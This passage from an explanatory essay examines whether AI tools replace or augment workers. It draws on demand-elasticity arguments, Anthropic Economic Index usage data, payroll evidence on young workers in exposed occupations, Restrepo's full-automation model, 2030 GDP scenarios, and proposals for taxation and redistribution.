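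*There's no such thing as pro-worker AI* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI's effect on workers depends on the economy, particularly on demand, rather than on the technology. A tool that makes a product cheaper may lead people to buy so much more of it that the industry needs additional workers, even if machines do part of the job. The industry needs fewer workers if people buy little more, even if no machine has taken over any of their tasks.

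The elasticity of demand, e, is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one percent. Suppose a tool doubles what each worker produces in an hour, labor is the only cost, and the price halves along with the cost. Sales are then multiplied by 2^e. Each unit takes half as much labor, so employment is multiplied by 2^e ÷ 2, or 2^(e−1).

| Elasticity of demand (e) | Sales multiplied by | Employment multiplied by |
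|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |

The same tool cuts employment by 29% in one industry and doubles it in another. The formula doesn't depend on how the tool works, so it gives the same result for a tool that makes workers twice as fast at everything and for one that takes over half of their work at negligible cost. For the electricians with the better cable strippers, it implies an elasticity of about 1.4 in the case where they gained and about 0.8 in the case where they lost.

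Tadepalli's example of low elasticity is fertilizer. It makes farm work more productive without doing any of the farmer's tasks, but people do not eat much more when food gets cheaper, so farms need fewer workers. Consumers spend the savings on other things, which creates work elsewhere, though not necessarily for farmworkers.

Cash machines took over some of bank tellers' tasks, but banks opened more branches, which helped teller employment. That employment fell later, when smartphones made mobile banking possible and banks needed fewer branches. Tadepalli concludes that the cash machine, an automation technology, helped tellers and that the iPhone, which nobody designed to imitate workers, harmed them.

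The second half of this example is open to challenge. A customer who deposits a check or transfers money by phone is using software to do something a teller used to do, which the task model counts as automation, whatever Apple intended. The iPhone also doesn't seem to have made tellers' expertise more valuable, as the definition of pro-worker technology requires. But the example does show that an invention's purpose is a poor guide to its effects.

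Defenders can also point out that the task model already includes demand through the productivity effect, and the growth of bank branches is an example of that effect. The model's firmer prediction is that the labor share will fall in industries that automate, which can happen even if those industries add jobs.

Although demand matters, technologies still differ. Autor, Chin and colleagues found that automation and augmentation patents had opposite effects on employment, which there would be no reason to expect if the importance of demand made all technologies alike. And once machines do all of a job, no elasticity of demand can save it, because selling more units doesn't create work when each unit takes no labor.

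Tadepalli's strong claim, that there is no such thing as pro-worker AI, therefore goes too far. But Tadepalli is right about the narrower claim that, without knowing something about a tool's market, we cannot predict whether making workers faster will lead the industry to employ more of them.

### Whether anyone can sort tools in advance

Policymakers who want to fund pro-worker tools have to identify those tools before employers have used them for years. Joshua Gans, who co-wrote "The Turing Transformation", doubts that they can. In a critique of the pro-worker paper, he sees a paradox in its definition: expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, but a tool that gives workers new abilities makes those abilities less scarce.

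Gans compares expertise-leveling tools with education. When few people could read and write, those who could earned a premium, which disappeared once schools taught everyone. Nobody concludes that universal schooling was bad for workers, so Gans sees no reason to be less enthusiastic about software that spreads skills.

The comparison is a good argument against treating losses to incumbents as decisive, but a weaker description of AI. Graduates take what they have learned to their next employer, whereas the junior patent lawyers showed no average gain in skill once the tool was gone. If the know-how stays in the software, the software's owner can charge for it, which is the shift in bargaining power that worries Brynjolfsson.

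The practical difficulty of predicting a tool's effect is harder to answer. One of the pro-worker paper's own examples is More Like This, a search tool that helps US patent examiners find earlier inventions. It might let examiners spend more time on difficult judgments, or it might let the patent office hire fewer examiners. Tadepalli points out that someone awarding a prize or a research grant for such a tool could not know which would happen. Gans has the same doubt about an AI assistant for teachers, which might make good teachers more effective or let less qualified people do the job.

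Autor and Manyika (2025) offer a partial answer in *A Better Way to Think About AI*. They argue that AI can automate some tasks and collaborate on others, but cannot do both in the same task at once. Which it does depends largely on how it is designed. An automation tool works without its user's expertise, while a collaboration tool, like a stethoscope, is of little use without it.

Aircraft cockpits contain both automation and augmentation tools. In 2009, the autopilot on Air France Flight 447 flew the plane until ice blocked its airspeed sensors, then abruptly disconnected, leaving control to pilots who were out of practice at flying by hand. They could not work out what was happening, and the plane crashed. A heads-up display projects flight data into the pilot's line of sight but leaves the flying to the pilot, who stays in practice. Autor and Manyika report that airlines have had fewer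 tail strikes and burst tires when pilots land with these displays than when automatic systems land the plane.

An engineer can tell these designs apart before a plane leaves the ground by asking who does the task and how well. But an airline can't predict from the answer how many pilots it will need or what it will have to pay them. Autor and Manyika also say that the outcome depends on how people use a tool. Experts tend to treat a chatbot as a collaborator, while novices often treat the same chatbot as an oracle. They recommend collaboration only where full automation is not yet achievable, so the right design for a task changes as AI improves.

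The patent research on employment gives some further support to sorting, but its results are averages over thousands of inventions and several decades. A government could perhaps use such averages to shift a large research budget, accepting that many individual grants would be mistakes, but it could not use them to certify More Like This.

Critics of sorting technologies sometimes do it themselves. Agrawal and colleagues advise engineers to look for skills that bring unusually high incomes and build machines that let many more people benefit from those skills. An engineer who took this advice would have to predict who would gain from a new machine, and would be as uncertain about demand as a grant committee.

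The tax and training incentives that Brynjolfsson prefers avoid much of the problem, because a government can change the cost of labor without judging whether any particular tool replaces or complements workers. A clerk who processes an order for $3 would lose the task to software that does it for $2.90. If a payroll tax cut lowered the employer's cost of labor by 5%, the clerk's cost would drop to $2.85 and the clerk would keep the task.

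Tadepalli calls such policies coherent but considers them redistribution under a misleading name. The example suggests that they do more than redistribute, because they also change which machines companies buy. Gans's position is closer to Brynjolfsson's than the critique implies. Gans wants economists to identify a market failure before they promote any type of technology. The lecture *Is the Dividing Line between AI Automation and Labour Clear?* (Gans, 2025) lists favorable tax treatment of capital and too little investment in training among the arguments for limiting competition from AI. A general cut in payroll taxes would address the first problem without anyone having to classify machines, whereas the tax on marginal automation that Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo propose would require tax officials to decide which machines automate.

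## Job data so far, and AI that could do most work

It is hard to classify AI tools as automating or augmenting work before employers have used them, but many people now use AI at work and leave records of that use. Since February 2025, Anthropic has published statistics on conversations with Claude in the Anthropic Economic Index.

### What chatbot records measure

Anthropic's software sorts each conversation into one of five types, and Anthropic (2026) counts two as automation. In a directive conversation, the user hands over a whole task, such as translating a document. In a feedback loop, for example, the user has Claude edit an email and then asks for a more casual version. The other three, which count as augmentation, are working through a task over several rounds, having Claude check the user's own work, and learning.

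The split between automation and augmentation in chats with Claude has stayed close to even. Automation has been more common among businesses that connect their own software to Claude through its programming interface.

| Report | Augmentation in chat | Automation through the programming interface |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 57% | No figure |
| September 2025 | About 50% | 77% |
| January 2026 | 52% | Still dominant |
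| March 2026 | 53% | Down sharply |

The 77% comes from Anthropic's first study of business traffic, and the two most recent chat figures from PPC Land, a marketing trade publication.

The drop in the last row may not mean that businesses delegated less. Programmers were moving from the chat window to Claude Code, a tool that writes software with little supervision and uses the same interface. Claude Code breaks a job into many small requests, and Anthropic (2026) labels each request as a separate task. PPC Land attributes the drop to a change in how workflows are classified.

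In the latest edition, from June 2026, Anthropic did not update the overall split in its main text but compared how much people delegate. A typical chat that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt.

The split also depends on which data are used and how they are classified. Jadhav and Danve (2026), in *The AI Skills Shift*, used the same index and found 79% augmentation. They used its data on 3,364 types of task instead of its count of conversations, and they classed feedback loops, 32.5% of the total, as augmentation. Anthropic classes feedback loops as automation, which would make their data about 54% automation.

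Even an agreed count would not measure an effect on jobs, as the translator example shows. In February 2026, 42% of chats were personal and did not concern paid work. Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 users, and those who delegated most were the most optimistic about their own pay and job security. The respondents are not typical workers, since about 30% have computing or mathematical jobs. They were more worried about others than about themselves, and over a third put the chance that a junior colleague would lose their job within a year above 60%.

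### Young workers in exposed occupations

Payroll records are better evidence on junior jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use data from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. Their sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how susceptible an occupation's tasks are to language models.

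Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three groups, it rose about 10%. Their employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

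Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew about 10%. Employment rose 6% across the whole sample and 4% even in the most exposed group of occupations.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, also describes few layoffs but reduced hiring. Base pay has hardly diverged, although the payroll data exclude bonuses and shares.

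Brynjolfsson and colleagues then used the Economic Index to test whether the type of AI use matters. Where the share of automated use was one standard deviation higher, employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 was about 10 percentage points lower. The difference was under 4 points for those aged 26 to 30 and shrank further with age. Where augmentation was higher, employment growth was not clearly different for young workers but was about 2 points higher for those aged 41 to 49. With more recent editions of the index, the result for automation held, but the pattern across levels of augmentation was mixed.

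The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly delegate to Claude, as we would expect if the case for augmentation is right. But the test relies on the index, so it has the same weaknesses. For example, the occupations with the lowest augmentation scores also have very little Claude use of any kind. Still, the finding suggests that how people use Claude gives some information about jobs.

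### Other explanations

The paper's results are correlations, and several other things changed for young office workers at about the same time, including a sharp rise in interest rates from March 2022. However, the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure, and adjusting for that sensitivity leaves the estimate almost unchanged. Excluding technology firms and computer occupations also makes little difference.

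Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Exposed occupations employ many more graduates, and pandemic schooling may have left recent graduates less prepared. Employment growth is 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed group than in the least exposed group, but adjusting for education reduces the gap to 9 points. In a second sample, the adjusted gap is 6 points and not statistically significant. The adjustment may remove part of AI's effect, because language models are good at the written, standardized knowledge that colleges teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as a range. They also find that employment in more and less exposed occupations diverges even where few workers are graduates, which schooling does not easily explain.

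The pandemic also complicates the timing. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to other occupations up to mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. Roughly the first 13 points of that decline reversed the pandemic boom, and the rest took exposed occupations below their old baseline. Remote work is another possible explanation. Lambert and Schindler found that it accounts for much of the apparent link with AI in job postings and professional profiles, but it accounts for little of the link in the payroll data.

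National data give a weaker result. For 2022 to 2024, the Census Bureau's American Community Survey shows a gap of 2.2% between the most and least exposed young workers, with a margin of error that includes zero. The comparable gap in the payroll sample, which overrepresents large firms, is 13.2%. In Denmark, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers to administrative records and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. It could rule out average effects of more than about 2%. The data end before the spread of agents that work for hours without supervision.

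Entry-level hiring can fall while total employment stays healthy, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample. In a Washington Post interview of August 19, 2026, excerpted in Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026), Brynjolfsson said there was "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction". He expects unemployment in 2030 to be within its historical range. He also warned that companies that stop hiring beginners will later lack experienced staff, and he still wants policies favoring AI that complements people.

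Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, reported that Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, also saw no significant impact of AI on the US labor market in July 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The data so far do not settle that prediction, because they cover the early years of a technology that is still improving quickly.

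### When computing can do all the work

Transformative AI is AI that can do enough human work to change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *We Won't Be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) applies the task model to the extreme case, in which computers can do every economically valuable task and computing power keeps growing.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential to growth, from supplementary work, which is not and might include hospitality or the arts. A shortage of bottleneck work would hold back everything else. As computing power expands, firms automate all the bottleneck work, because the number of people cannot grow fast enough to keep up. People may keep some of the supplementary work.

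From then on, a worker contributes only as much as the computing that could do the same job. A simplified version of the result is:

Y = A × (C + hL)

Y is output, C is the amount of computing power, L is the number of workers, h is the number of units of computing needed to replace one worker, and A is what each unit of computing adds to output. The wage is A × h. An employer will not pay more, because it could rent the computing instead. Competition keeps the wage from falling below A × h, because each worker hired frees h units of computing for other uses.

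Suppose that there are 100 workers and that A and h are both 1.

| Computing power | Output | Wage bill | Labor share | Fall in output if half the workers quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% | 25% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 5% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.5% |

The last column explains the paper's title. Wages stay the same in every row, but the labor share falls toward zero because output grows with computing power and the workforce does not. Wages can still change if, for example, better software halves the computing that a job needs. If nothing else changes, pay for that job also halves.

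In this economy, inventing new tasks for people no longer protects the labor share, because a computer can do each new task too.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Restrepo describes a limit but doesn't say when it would be reached. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the next few years for the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic. In the model, AI automates a growing share of cognitive work, and displaced workers have to look for jobs in other occupations.

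| Scenario | US GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Effect on workers |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | Unemployment rises by 0.1 percentage points |
| Substantial | 8% higher | Cognitive employment falls by 4% |
| Extreme | 32% higher | Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed |

The GDP figure for the modest scenario follows from the dollar amounts in *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026). In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed US adults, and the median respondent's expectations matched the substantial scenario. Anthropic does not say which scenario is most likely, according to Fortune (2026).

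The extreme scenario also lowers the labor share from 60% to 45.2%. If GDP without AI is 100, workers earn 60. With AI, GDP is 132.4 and workers earn 59.8. Capital owners' income rises from 40 to 72.6, about 81%. Total labor income holds steady only because other workers' gains offset what unemployed cognitive workers lose.

### Whether augmentation is a passing phase

Mechanize, a start-up, argues in *The Future of AI Is Already Written* (2025) that nobody can steer AI away from full automation. It says inventors working separately often arrive at the same technology once its components exist, so a company or country that holds back only lets others get there first. In its view, tools that assist workers may sell well for a time, but machines that replace workers entirely will eventually outcompete them because they are worth more to employers. Mechanize sells simulated workplaces for training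 AI agents and aims to automate all work, so it gains if customers and investors accept this argument.

Governments have held back some technologies, including human cloning and, in several countries, nuclear power, which is some evidence that they could hold back full automation too. Mechanize's founders could reply that full automation is worth far more than either, so the pressure to adopt it would be far greater. But even if full automation is inevitable, tax rates and research funding could still affect which tasks companies automate first and how long people have to adjust. A delay of 20 years would matter to workers because it is half a career.

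Narayanan also disagrees about where AI will lead. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a lecture to AI researchers, Narayanan argues that AI will amplify what people can do, and that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. Companies first have to turn an invention into products and then reorganize around them, as they did with electricity. Narayanan advises people to develop judgment, taste and skills that complement AI, but accepts that self-improving AI could prove this forecast wrong. In a June 2026 Wall Street Journal panel, summarized in MIT News' *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?*, Autor likewise stresses that technology creates as well as automates.

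Three claims support this position: AI is too unreliable to work alone, people have better judgment, and customers want to deal with people. The first has weakened most, because agents now work for hours without supervision. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked.

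The same study supports the claim about judgment, at least for now. Human attention has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Even nontechnical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so they build tools to monitor the agents instead. Hiring managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgment over technical knowledge. Yet the company also hires a smaller share of junior technical staff, who would normally acquire that judgment on the job. AI could also take over more of the monitoring. Anthropic is growing fast and builds the technology, so its need for people may be a poor guide to an insurance company's.

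Adoption elsewhere is slower, as Narayanan expects. According to Zhao Ying (2026) of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, McCrory said at a Harvard event in September 2026 that the range of tasks AI can do on its own doubles every four to seven months, but that large companies see little benefit until they reorganize their data. This explains a delay, but it does not show that human work will keep its value once companies have reorganized.

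The third claim, about customers, could still hold even if AI were perfect. Restrepo's result depends on buyers accepting a machine's work as equal to a person's. If people always spent a tenth of their income on services they wanted from other people, such as live music or care for an elderly parent, labor would keep at least a tenth of all income, and pay for that work would rise with the economy. Nobody knows how large that fraction would be when the machine's version costs almost nothing.

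### Ownership and political power

Brynjolfsson's case for augmentation depends on employers needing workers. If employers no longer need them, better tools cannot restore workers' bargaining power, and in the last row of Restrepo's example, a strike by half the workforce would reduce output by only 0.5%. Most people's income would then depend on what they own or what governments give them. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) therefore puts inequality first among the problems that a shrinking role for labor would create.

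How much redistribution this would take depends on the goal. As Tabarrok (2026) stresses in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, workers as a group would need no transfer in the extreme scenario for 2030 to keep the income they would have had without AI. Restoring their old 60% share of GDP would mean moving about 15% of GDP to them each year, or 27% of all capital income. Either way, the unemployed cognitive workers would need support.

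Governments would also need new revenue, because many rely heavily on taxing wages. McCrory has suggested taxing consumption, along with a "token tax" on the text that AI models process. The token tax would discourage excessive automation, much as a tobacco tax discourages smoking. In July 2026, more than 200 economists, executives and researchers, including Acemoglu, signed an open letter urging policymakers to study AI's economic effects and set up guardrails before the transformation arrives.

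The owners of AI would have the means and a motive to resist such taxes, though voters would still outnumber them. A public fund that held shares in AI companies could pay everyone a dividend, but that would depend on politics too. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from its oil wealth since 1982, and since 2016 its politicians have repeatedly paid less than the formula in state law provides.
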